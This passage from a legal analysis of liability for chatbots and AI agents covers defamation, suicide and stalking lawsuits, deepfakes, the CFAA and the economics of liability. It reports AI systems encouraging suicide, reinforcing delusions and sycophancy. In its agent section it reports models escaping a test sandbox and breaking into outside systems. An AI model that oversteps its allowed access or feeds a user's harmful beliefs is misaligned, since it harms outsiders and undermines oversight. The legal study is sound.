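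Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a report from a small website that follows AI lawsuits, describes a similar problem in a federal case in Illinois. James Keene, a former FBI operative, complained in May 2025 that Google had described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He says Google privately apologised for an "unknown error". He alleges that in September 2026 an AI Overview instead called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". If the court finds this is also false, it may have to decide whether a complaint about murders gave Google notice of a different error about drugs.

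A broad duty to act after notice could lead companies to block every answer about anyone who complains, including accurate ones, and about other people with the same name. Wilkinson saw the same danger in *Zeran*, but it is milder here because Google would only withhold its own summary and leave the underlying web pages available, whereas AOL would have deleted a user's message.

Google asked Adams to consider its disclaimers, but she did not decide what legal effect such warnings have because she had no evidence of their wording or of who saw them. Google also assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory. Starbuck can now proceed to discovery, but to win he will still need clear and convincing evidence of actual malice.

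### The airline and its chatbot

A related question is whether businesses are liable for false answers when they offer someone else's AI system. A Canadian tribunal addressed it in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that he could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page that ruled out such requests after travel, and Air Canada refused to give him the reduction.

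Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and ruled that the company was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

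Moffatt's claim against Air Canada was for *negligent misrepresentation*, which protects a person who reasonably relies on careless information and loses money, even if their reputation is unharmed. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another, so Air Canada was liable despite the link to the correct policy. Cason expected Riehl to do more checking, but Riehl had specific reasons for doubt, whereas Moffatt was asking an airline about its own fares.

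The Air Canada decision resolved a small claim and does not bind other courts. It was still right to reject the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity, because a chatbot can neither pay a judgment nor improve its safeguards in response to one. The finding of carelessness is harder to extend to the furniture shop. Air Canada knew its refund policy and could have tested the chatbot against it, but the shop has no list of which local tradespeople have criminal records. Rivers also did not have to divide the blame between the airline and a software supplier.

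### The user who repeats the falsehood

The customer who asked about shelves has not defamed anyone by reading the answer. If he tells his neighbours that the contractor is a convicted fraudster, he becomes a speaker himself and owes the contractor a duty to take reasonable care to check the accusation.

A warning that answers may be wrong can help the laboratory but hurt the customer. If he saw the warning, he will struggle to explain why he passed on an accusation of crime without checking it. Riehl acted as a careful user should under the law, since he investigated and published nothing.

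In the United States, a customer who pastes the answer into the home-improvement forum may have a defence under Section 230, which protects users as well as services. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal*, the California Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had reposted someone else's article. If the laboratory created the accusation, the customer could argue that he only reposted information from another provider. It is unclear whether judges would accept this argument for text that his own question prompted, and the defence would not cover anything he added or said aloud.

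### The contractor's best target

The contractor is a private person, so he only needs to prove negligence. The accusation is specific and easy to disprove, and the customer who read it is the necessary third party. He should look for evidence of a lost job, such as testimony that the customer hired someone else because of the answer. Presumed damages are less certain, because Cason required actual malice for them when the statement concerned a matter of public interest.

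Suppose he then emails both companies a certificate showing that he has no criminal record, and the assistant later repeats the accusation to another customer.

| Defendant | Claim over the first answer | Claim over the repeated answer |
|---|---|---|
| The customer who received it | No liability unless he repeats it | The same for the second customer |
| The shop | Good defence: it neither wrote nor saw the words, unless its instructions encouraged invented answers | Poor defence: it could have stopped the assistant from discussing tradespeople |
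| The laboratory | Reasonable defence if it took care to reduce errors, but its model composed the words | Weaker, depending on whether it could have prevented the repetition |

A customer who keeps the AI system's answer to himself has the best defence, because he published nothing. The shop that offers the system initially has a stronger defence than the laboratory that developed it, because the shop's role resembles CompuServe's and it knows less about why models invent facts.

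The laboratory will cite *Walters* and its own efforts to reduce errors. But its warnings may not help much if they appear only in its terms of use, which the shop's customers never saw. The contractor will need an expert who can identify a precaution a careful laboratory would have taken, such as training the model not to state, without a source, that a named person has a conviction.

After the complaint, the shop may become easier to hold liable than the laboratory. It can add a sentence to the assistant's instructions forbidding it to discuss tradespeople, and a furniture business loses little by doing so. The laboratory would have to change a model that many other businesses use, and it may not be able to see the shop's conversations. But it could still block the false claim about this contractor. If the contractor complains only to the shop, the laboratory can say it was never told,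 an excuse the contractor could easily have prevented by sending it the complaint too.

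## Who is liable when a chatbot's output leads to injury or abuse?

The furniture shop's assistant also told a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injured the customer. Unlike the contractor, whose claim is about his reputation, this customer doesn't need to prove publication or a false statement about anyone, but an injury claim has three other hurdles.

Strict liability generally applies only if a *product* caused the injury. According to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), the prevailing theory is that software is not a product, and information is even less likely to count as one. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. Someone who can't show that a product caused the injury can still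 sue for negligence.

*Causation* is difficult to prove if a person's deliberate choice came between the output and the harm. Lawyers call a later act that relieves the first wrongdoer of liability a *superseding cause*, and suicide and crime are the traditional examples.

The First Amendment may also protect a chatbot's output. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* cites a "mountain of case-law precedent" for dismissing claims that blame films, games and other media for a death.

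The customer with the stained table can show causation fairly easily, because the customer did exactly what the assistant recommended. The shop and the laboratory would cite the mushroom case. The comparison is imperfect, because Putnam printed what other people had written, while the laboratory's model generated its advice in answer to one person's question. Most of the lawsuits so far are harder, because they concern people who killed themselves or attacked someone after long conversations with a chatbot.

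### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to AI characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew to his bedroom and believed he was in love with one of the characters. Some of the conversations were sexual. In his last messages, in February 2024, he asked the character what it would say if he could "come home" to it right then, and it urged him to. He killed himself moments later. Those messages did not mention suicide, but Garcia says earlier ones did.

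She sued the company, its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of her claims to continue. Conway had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the app harmed Sewell.

The companies argued that they owed Garcia's son no duty. Under Florida law, people usually have no duty to prevent someone else's suicide unless they have custody of that person, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that nobody at Character.AI had physical custody of him. But Florida also imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it, and Conway held that releasing the app to the public met this test if the companies knew of its dangers.

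Even after establishing a duty, Garcia would have had to persuade a jury that the app caused her son's death. A therapist who did not know he used the app had blamed his problems on social media.

Conway drew on a case about the ride-hailing company Lyft to decide whether Character.AI was a product. A driver had hit the plaintiff, who said that Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The judge in that case treated Lyft's app as a product because the claim was about a defect in the app, not ideas it expressed. Conway likewise accepted Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia blamed defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of an age check, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters that imitated human habits such as stuttering.

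Goldman called this line "illusory" in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, since nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also argued that an app can't be defective for lacking an age check, because the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring one. The second argument became weaker in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*.

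His first argument is right about some of the defects. A company can check a user's age without reading any conversations, so the age-check claim resembles the ones about late-night notifications on social media. But a stutter consists entirely of words in the output. On a social network, the line between the app and the words also separates the company's work from its users' posts. A chatbot company produces both, so for chatbots the line matters only for product liability and free speech.

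### Are a chatbot's words speech?

The companies relied mainly on their users' right to receive the characters' messages, rather than on their own right to speak. Conway let them raise this right on their users' behalf, as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller defend the rights of its young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. Speech has to express something, and she relied on Justice Barrett's doubt in *Moody* about whether any person makes an expressive choice when the decision is left to a language model.

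FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* describes her analysis as "cursory", and Goldman wrote that "of course" words strung together are speech. They have the better argument on this point, because a conversation in English communicates ideas no matter how it was produced, and a ruling that it is not speech would let the government censor chatbots almost freely.

Garcia could still have won after losing this point. The First Amendment did not protect *Soldier of Fortune* from liability, and private messages that a company's system composes for a 14-year-old differ from a novel sold to the general public. Goldman himself was uneasy about invoking a listener's rights when the listener had allegedly become addicted and then died.

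### Google as a supplier

Google did not make or distribute Character.AI. The startup's founders had built a chatbot model called LaMDA while working at Google. Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and they left to start Character.AI. Google later supplied the company with cloud computing, and in August 2024 it licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired the founders.

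Garcia argued that Google was liable as the maker of a *component part*. Under Florida law, such a maker is liable if the part was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in building the part into a product and doing so made the product defective. Conway said Google would not be liable merely because Character.AI had used technology similar to what Google had published. But Garcia alleged that Google employees had originally built the underlying model and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing services.

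Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted the wrong, a claim that requires actual knowledge and substantial help. Google's own researchers had warned that people might read too much into a chatbot's words. In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court found Twitter not liable because it offered terrorists the same service as everyone else, whereas Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character.AI's needs.

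Goldman feared that the ruling could make any company that supplies a model for other people's products strictly liable for the results, and that developers would respond by refusing to share their models. The ruling does not go that far when a laboratory sells standard access to its model and has no part in designing the furniture shop's assistant. But the laboratory could still be liable if the model itself was defective, as a model that recommends mixing dangerous chemicals might be.

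The case ended before anyone tested these theories with evidence. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) reports that the two companies agreed in January 2026 to settle it, along with similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. By then Character.AI had already banned users under 18 from open-ended chat. No jury decided what caused Sewell's death, and Conway's ruling does not bind other judges.

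### Raine and the coordinated cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods, although OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of his messages about self-harm.

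OpenAI denied causing his death. In its answer to the complaint that November, it stated that he had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use.

The argument about terms of use looks weak. Manufacturers have to expect some misuse, and a teenager in crisis is unlikely to stop because of a contract. OpenAI could also foresee the general danger, since JURIST reports that the company disclosed in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of its 800 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week. Adam's history of risk is a more serious defence because it raises the question of whether he would have died anyway. The flagged messages, if the Raines can prove them, would be their best evidence because they would show that OpenAI's system had identified a particular user in danger and continued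 the conversation.

Other families and users brought similar cases. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a suit by the parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin, who blame his mental illness and suicide on ChatGPT after its upgrade to GPT-4o. Some plaintiffs, including Jacob Irwin and Allan Brooks, are suing over harm to themselves. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) lists the main allegations as reinforcing delusional beliefs, endorsing suicidal thoughts and telling people how to harm themselves.

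On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy combined twelve of these cases, including the Raines', for joint handling in San Francisco as proceeding 5431. His order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), records that OpenAI supported the move and Adam's father opposed it. Murphy paused all twelve cases until a judge could take charge of them. He set no trial date and did not consider whether OpenAI was liable.

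The plaintiffs who asked for coordination blamed features that affect every conversation, including a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, constant availability and *sycophancy* (the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes). This approach fits the distinction Conway drew in *Garcia* and may also help them prove a design defect under the *Restatement*. If an earlier or later version of ChatGPT challenged delusions more often, a plaintiff could present it as the reasonable alternative design. A single answer about suicide methods is much harder to describe as a design, even though it may be the most shocking evidence at a trial.

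### Nine states sue OpenAI

State governments have mostly avoided the question of what caused a particular death. Florida, for example, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer-protection law in June 2026. In September a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate suits, which share the same lawyers and many identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising its products as safe, especially to parents, when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide, violence and delusions, and giving dangerous medical advice. The states also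 accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. No judge or jury has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

The deception claims avoid much of the difficulty in *Garcia*. OpenAI's statements about safety are its own, so a state can challenge them without resolving whether ChatGPT is a product or whose speech its answers are, and the First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising. New Mexico used a similar claim against Meta. The states must still show that OpenAI's promises were specific enough to be false, which is easier for a stated age rating than for a word like "trustworthy".

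Consumer-protection law is less useful to a patient who followed a chatbot's bad medical advice. A state can obtain penalties and changes to a product, but the patient usually wants compensation and has to prove that the advice caused the injury. The claim also depends on the content of the advice, so OpenAI can cite the mushroom case in its defense.

### When the user meant to do harm

Someone who contributes to a user's crime may still be liable for the harm. A person who hands car keys to a drunk friend, for example, may be liable for a crash, because the risk of a crash is what made handing over the keys careless. The crime is more likely to break the chain of causation if the defendant had no reason to expect it. New York's highest court excused Meta, Google and Reddit for this reason in the Buffalo case.

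A woman alleges in federal court that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has made the same argument in this case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

The Buffalo ruling helps OpenAI, but the facts may differ. A social network showed the Buffalo killer posts that other people had written for anyone to read, whereas a chatbot answers one user's questions and its developer may have a record of them. If the gunman asked ChatGPT only general questions, OpenAI's position is strong. If he described his plan and ChatGPT helped him refine it, a jury could reasonably find that the danger was foreseeable, at least if OpenAI had tools that should have detected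 the plan.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT had convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose". According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, his own estate alleges in a separate federal suit that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate has the more sympathetic claim because Adams did not choose to use ChatGPT and could not have protected herself by ignoring it. It must still explain why his decision to kill her was not a superseding cause. Its best answer is probably that feeding a user's paranoia about a named person makes violence against that person more likely.

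A claim would be much stronger if the company knew that a particular user was dangerous. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI over a former boyfriend who she says used ChatGPT while stalking her. The first claim in her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), is for *negligent entrustment*, which means giving a dangerous thing to someone the defendant knows or should know will misuse it. OpenAI said it first learned of the situation on 8 April and suspended the man's account then, but her lawyer said it had refused to act for months. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge kept the account closed and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers the man's chat logs. The order protected her while the case continued, but did not establish that OpenAI was at fault.

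OpenAI could manage a duty to act on warnings like hers, because the victim supplies the name and the evidence, but a duty to discover dangerous users would be far more intrusive. Suicide alone comes up in conversations with 1.2 million people a week, so OpenAI could not have a trained employee read every worrying conversation carefully. It would probably block or report many harmless people, including novelists and patients, for the same reason that hosts delete lawful posts after a complaint.

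### Images made with Grok

A user's wrongdoing gives an AI company a weaker excuse when the chatbot's output is itself the abuse. Women have brought a proposed class action in California against Elon Musk's AI company over images made with its chatbot, Grok, that show them in sexual situations. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas. The ruling did not decide whether the company is liable.

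The Florida State University gunman still had to take a weapon to the campus after he closed ChatGPT. When someone asks Grok for a sexual image of a real woman, the request alone is enough to produce it. The user chooses the victim, and the user's decision to publish the image may cause most of the damage. But the company's system makes the image, so the company can hardly describe the request as an unrelated later event. The company could also prevent the harm by filtering its system's output, without predicting what anyone would do afterwards.

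Section 230 is unlikely to protect the company, because Grok created a new sexual image even if the user supplied an ordinary photograph. The company would do better to argue that it took reasonable care. That defence is plausible if Grok blocked nearly all such requests and the few users who got past its safeguards needed unusual effort, but it is weak if a plain request was enough.

### Criminal liability in Germany

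Criminal law usually requires more than carelessness. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines who would be guilty under German law if someone used an AI model to make realistic images of child sexual abuse. Two public prosecutors and two legal scholars led the analysis, which applied the criminal code to hypothetical cases that varied the model's purpose, safeguards and method of release.

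They concluded that the user who deliberately requests the images is the main offender. German criminal law punishes only individuals, so a company cannot be guilty. However, an independent developer, a researcher or a company's legal representative might be guilty of assisting the user. The assistance must be intentional, but this includes *conditional intent*, which roughly means recognising that a crime may result and accepting it.

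It is hard to infer a developer's intent from a model that has many lawful uses, so the circumstances matter. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues list the developer's expertise, the quality of content moderation and features that help users share the images. A developer who releases an image model for making furniture catalogues and installs good filters has probably not accepted that someone will use it for abuse. One who advertises nude images, knows about the problem and removes the filters faces a much greater risk of liability. Moderation therefore tends to protect a developer here, whereas it exposed Prodigy to liability in 1995.

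The analysis interprets the statutes rather than recording convictions. A German prosecutor would still have to prove what the developer knew and accepted, while a victim suing for negligence need only prove what a careful developer would have done.

### When an agent acts

An AI *agent* carries out tasks for its user, such as buying goods or changing files, and may cause harm without anyone reading its output. American judges have started to consider who is responsible under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The Act applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation.

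In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), Amazon wanted to keep Perplexity's shopping assistant out of its online store. A user tells the assistant what to buy. The assistant then takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating Amazon's website. Amazon had told Perplexity that the assistant was not welcome, and in March a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep it out.

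On 4 August Judge Milan Smith of the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. He reasoned that "whoever" means a person, which in law includes a company, and that the assistant is only a tool, so somebody else must have accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, but the user's browser did, so Smith held that the user had probably accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help.

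Amazon objected that Perplexity's servers chose each step. This describes well how an agent differs from an ordinary browser, and Smith acknowledged that little earlier case law addressed who is responsible for an agent. His answer depends heavily on which computer sent the request. If Perplexity ran the same assistant entirely on its own servers, his reasoning would suggest that Perplexity was responsible, even though the user gave the same instruction and received the same goods. Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026) reports that the judges noted limits to their holding. In September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

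Smith's approach is harder to apply when nobody asked for the access. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) discusses two incidents that became public in July. During a test, an OpenAI system escaped from its sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had broken into other companies' systems during security tests. Some instructions described the environment as simulated, but a configuration error had given the models access to outside systems.

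No outside user was involved, so the obvious candidates for liability are OpenAI and Anthropic. But the hacking law requires intentional access, and no employee of either had decided to break into the affected companies. Techdirt reports a general view that prosecutors are therefore unlikely to bring charges. It compares the incidents with the Morris worm, a program that disabled much of the early internet in 1988. Robert Morris, who wrote it, was convicted. He had not meant to do so much damage, but he had deliberately sent the program into other people's computers.

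A negligence claim requires no such intent. A company that tests a hacking agent in a badly sealed sandbox may have failed to take reasonable care. Iowa's suit against OpenAI includes a separate claim about its testing of autonomous agents.

Ordinary users could face the same problem. Suppose a customer asks an agent to find the cheapest shelves in town, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computer to read its price list, damaging the system. By Smith's reasoning, the customer may have accessed the computer but intended only to buy shelves. The developer built an agent that would break in, but did not choose the target. The supplier would have a better negligence claim against the developer, which could have tested for such behaviour, than against the customer, who gave an innocent instruction and could not have predicted how the agent would carry it out.

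## How should the cost be divided among developer, deployer and user?

If a shopping agent breaks into a supplier's computer, a judge will ask whether its developer was careless. Economists ask which liability rule would lead companies and users to take the precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, treat damages as a way to make whoever creates a risk bear its cost. They accept some risk, because each further precaution tends to cost more and achieve less.

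### Four economic tests

Economists usually start with the *least-cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. The furniture shop may be that party for the dangerous cleaning advice, because it can tell its assistant in one sentence to discuss only deliveries and stock. The laboratory is that party for a model's general tendency to invent facts. A court applying negligence has to work out which precautions each company should have taken. Strict liability makes a company pay for every accident, which gives it a reason to find the worthwhile precautions itself.

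In theory, both rules can produce the same care. Let *p* be the chance of an accident, *X* the harm and *C(p)* the cost of getting the chance down to *p*. Under strict liability, a company chooses *p* to minimise

*pX + C(p)*

In Buiten and colleagues' version of fault-based liability, the company pays only for risk above the efficient level *p\**, so it minimises

*(p − p\*)X + C(p)*

The amount *p\*X* doesn't depend on what the company does, so the same *p* is best in both cases. Suppose the efficient chance of a €1 million accident is 1 per cent and the actual chance is 5 per cent. After an accident, the company would pay €800,000 under this fault rule and €1 million under strict liability. But a court applying the fault rule must estimate both percentages, which is very hard when an AI system fails rarely. This is the main reason Buiten and colleagues prefer strict liability for rare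 failures that hurt many people at once.

The least-cost avoider may not be able to pay. A company with only $100,000 loses the same amount whether it causes $100,000 of harm or $10 million, so the threat of damages gives it no added reason to prevent the larger harm. Strict liability doesn't solve this, and it can bankrupt small companies that were careful. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) describes a compromise from Hay and Spier, in which a product's users pay first for the harm they cause to others and the manufacturer covers whatever they can't pay. Research by Hans, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, found no support for the simple version of a theory that sometimes worries defendants, that juries blame a company merely because it is rich.

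The number of accidents also depends on how much people use a system. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to limit a use that remains dangerous. Strict liability makes it pay for those accidents too, so it may raise its price or abandon the riskiest uses. Buiten and colleagues give this as the reason most countries impose strict liability on drivers. But the company then pays for all the harm without collecting all the benefits, some of which may go to other firms that learn from its work, so it may withdraw a system that does more good than harm. Strict liability can also make victims less careful, unless their own fault reduces the award.

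Finally, someone has to be able to insure the risk. Strict liability makes the insurer's task simpler in one respect, because the insurer has to predict only how much harm will occur, not what a jury will call careless. But AI accidents may not be independent. Suppose 10,000 shops each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a $1 million injury. If the accidents are independent, an insurer can expect about 200 claims and $200 million in losses. If all the shops use the same model and one flaw would affect them all, the average loss is the same, but the insurer faces a 2 per cent chance of losing $10 billion at once.

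### A worked example

Suppose an AI system has a 10 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm to an outsider. The developer can cut the chance by 6 percentage points for $20,000, and the deployer can cut it by 2 points for $10,000. If both act, the chance falls by 8 points. The deployer has $100,000 in assets and no insurance, while the developer could pay the full $1 million.

Both precautions are worth taking. The developer's prevents $60,000 of expected harm for $20,000, and the deployer's prevents $20,000 for $10,000. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) mentions a disputed definition of negligence that also compares expected harm with the cost of avoiding it. Under that definition, either company would be negligent if it did nothing. Taking both precautions reduces the total cost from $100,000 to $50,000, of which $30,000 is for the precautions and $20,000 is the remaining expected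 harm.

The table assumes strict liability and no side deals between the companies.

| Who is liable | Who takes precautions | Chance of harm | Precautions plus expected harm | What the victim can collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer only | Nobody | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer only | Developer | 4% | $60,000 | $1 million |
| Both, with rights of contribution | Developer | 4% | $60,000 | $1 million |

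If only the deployer is liable, it can lose no more than $100,000, so its own precaution saves it just $2,000. It won't pay for the developer's precaution either, because that costs $20,000 and the 6-point reduction in risk saves the deployer only $6,000. The most valuable precaution goes unused because the deployer doesn't have enough money to cover the full loss.

If only the developer is liable, it takes its own precaution and the deployer does nothing. But the developer would gain $20,000 from the deployer's precaution, so it could offer, say, $12,000 off the licence fee to a deployer that takes that precaution. Both companies would be better off, and the chance of harm would fall to 2 per cent. This works only if the developer can check that the deployer took the precaution, which is harder with thousands of small customers.

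Making both liable, with a right of contribution, may shift part of the cost to the deployer but doesn't change who takes precautions. The victim collects $1 million from the developer, which then claims a contribution from the deployer, but the deployer can pay no more than $100,000. The deployer's precaution therefore still saves it only $2,000. The developer bears at least $900,000, so its own precaution saves it at least $54,000, and it takes that precaution. A discount could again solve the problem.

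If the deployer is richer, how the companies split the loss starts to matter. Under fixed percentages, the developer takes precautions only if its share exceeds a third, and the deployer only if its share exceeds a half, so a 40–60 split works. A 75–25 split, in proportion to how much risk each could have removed, gives the deployer only a $5,000 reason to spend $10,000, though it sounds fairer. Sharing by fault works better. If the developer was careful and the deployer was not, the deployer bears the whole loss, an expected $40,000, so it will spend $10,000 to avoid that.

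In the original example, a negligence rule leads to the same precautions as joint strict liability. The developer spends $20,000 to avoid liability, and the deployer still has too little to lose. But if the accident happens anyway, the developer was not negligent, so the victim collects $100,000 instead of $1 million.

The remaining risk also shows how the activity test works. Suppose the deployer can pay after all, both companies take precautions, and the system earns them $40,000 before those costs. Under negligence they spend $30,000 on precautions and keep $10,000, so they run the system even though it causes $20,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability they would have to pay for that harm too and would lose $10,000, so they would shut the system down. That is the right decision unless the system gives the public more than $10,000 of benefits that the companies can't charge for.

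The effects of real precautions may not simply add together. If either company's filter would be enough alone, each may leave the work to the other. If a safeguard fails unless both companies do their part, even an equal split of damages gives each too little reason to act. In an example from Buiten and colleagues, joint care would cut the chance of a €1 million accident from 5 to 3 per cent. Carelessness by either company adds €20,000 in expected harm, but a company that owes half the damages bears only €10,000 of it. Buiten and colleagues would charge each company €400,000 after an accident, so that each faces the full €20,000. This calculation again depends on percentages that a court is unlikely to know.

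### Strict liability for developers

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil is the best-known supporter of strict liability for developers. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Such activities are legally *abnormally dangerous*, meaning they are uncommon and can create large risks even when people are careful. Whoever undertakes them must pay for the harm they cause.

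The comparison is reasonable for training a model that might help someone attack a power grid. It is much less convincing for a shop's AI assistant that gives bad cleaning advice, since businesses now use such assistants routinely and the danger is ordinary. The worked example gives a better reason to make the developer pay for the bad cleaning advice, because the developer could have taken the most effective precaution and had the money to pay.

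Strict liability also suits defamation poorly because it encourages collateral censorship. Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, quotes the legal scholar Leslie Kendrick's warning that strict liability for harmful speech would "overdeter, or chill, valuable speech". Physical injuries raise this problem less often. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers strict liability for physical harm possible and perhaps desirable because it would make litigation cheaper, but notes that tort law has mostly not adopted it.

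Weil's more original proposal concerns disasters too large for any company to pay for. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that these account for most of the expected harm from AI. A developer has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond what would bankrupt it, so Weil would add punitive damages, meaning an award above the victim's loss, in smaller cases that came close to catastrophe.

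For example, suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage and a 1 in 100 chance of a related accident that costs $10 million. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million. To make the developer face that cost through the smaller accident alone, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages to a $10 million award. Even a large company might not survive this, and a jury could only guess the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. The punitive damages would be 1,000 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has said that awards of more than nine times will rarely be constitutional. US law also normally reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct.

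Developers could also respond by preventing the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepted that liability might give companies "strong incentives to eliminate warning shots" in this way. He would base the punitive award on how closely the two risks are correlated. If measures that prevent the small accident hardly reduce the risk of catastrophe, the award should be small. This is sensible in principle, but the court would have to estimate the correlation, which is another unknown.

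Some catastrophes may come without smaller accidents first. Weil concedes that his scheme would not work well if developers expected few near-misses. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he adds that liability can't make the leading laboratory pay for harm that results when its progress pushes competitors to rush.

Weil still wants liability at the centre of AI policy. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replied to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators had proper rules. By February 2026, his framework also included compulsory insurance that would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities (Harvard College, 2026). Insurance would make his proposal more credible because it provides money for at least medium-sized accidents. For catastrophes with no warning, van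 der Merwe and colleagues have the stronger position, because a regulator can act before anyone is hurt.

### A professional standard of care

Supporters of a negligence standard want courts to examine what developers did. The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma would license AI engineers and hold them to professional standards, as the law does with doctors. Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, argues that malpractice law is suited to fields in which experts disagree about the right method, because it accepts a range of competent practices. He nonetheless favours strict liability for AI in the short term, and expects courts to move towards professional or ordinary negligence standards as the field matures.

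A professional standard gives a careful developer some certainty and lets a court learn from experts. It also gives an injured person something specific to prove, such as that the developer skipped a safety test that competent developers run. Mark Walters lost his defamation case against OpenAI partly because he had no such evidence.

The companies largely set the standard themselves, an objection Goldman also raised about the Walters ruling. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* discusses the English *Bolam* rule, under which a professional is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion accepts the practice. Medicine has many thousands of doctors who work for different employers and can criticise each other, but a handful of frontier AI companies employ many of the people best qualified to testify. If these companies all release models after the same inadequate test, a custom-based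 rule could excuse them all. An ordinary negligence standard avoids this because a jury can find that a whole industry was careless.

Licensing also fits the structure of these companies badly, because an executive who is not an engineer may overrule an engineer who recommends another month of tests. Making the company liable for the decision seems more useful than binding the engineer to an oath.

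### Liability that follows control

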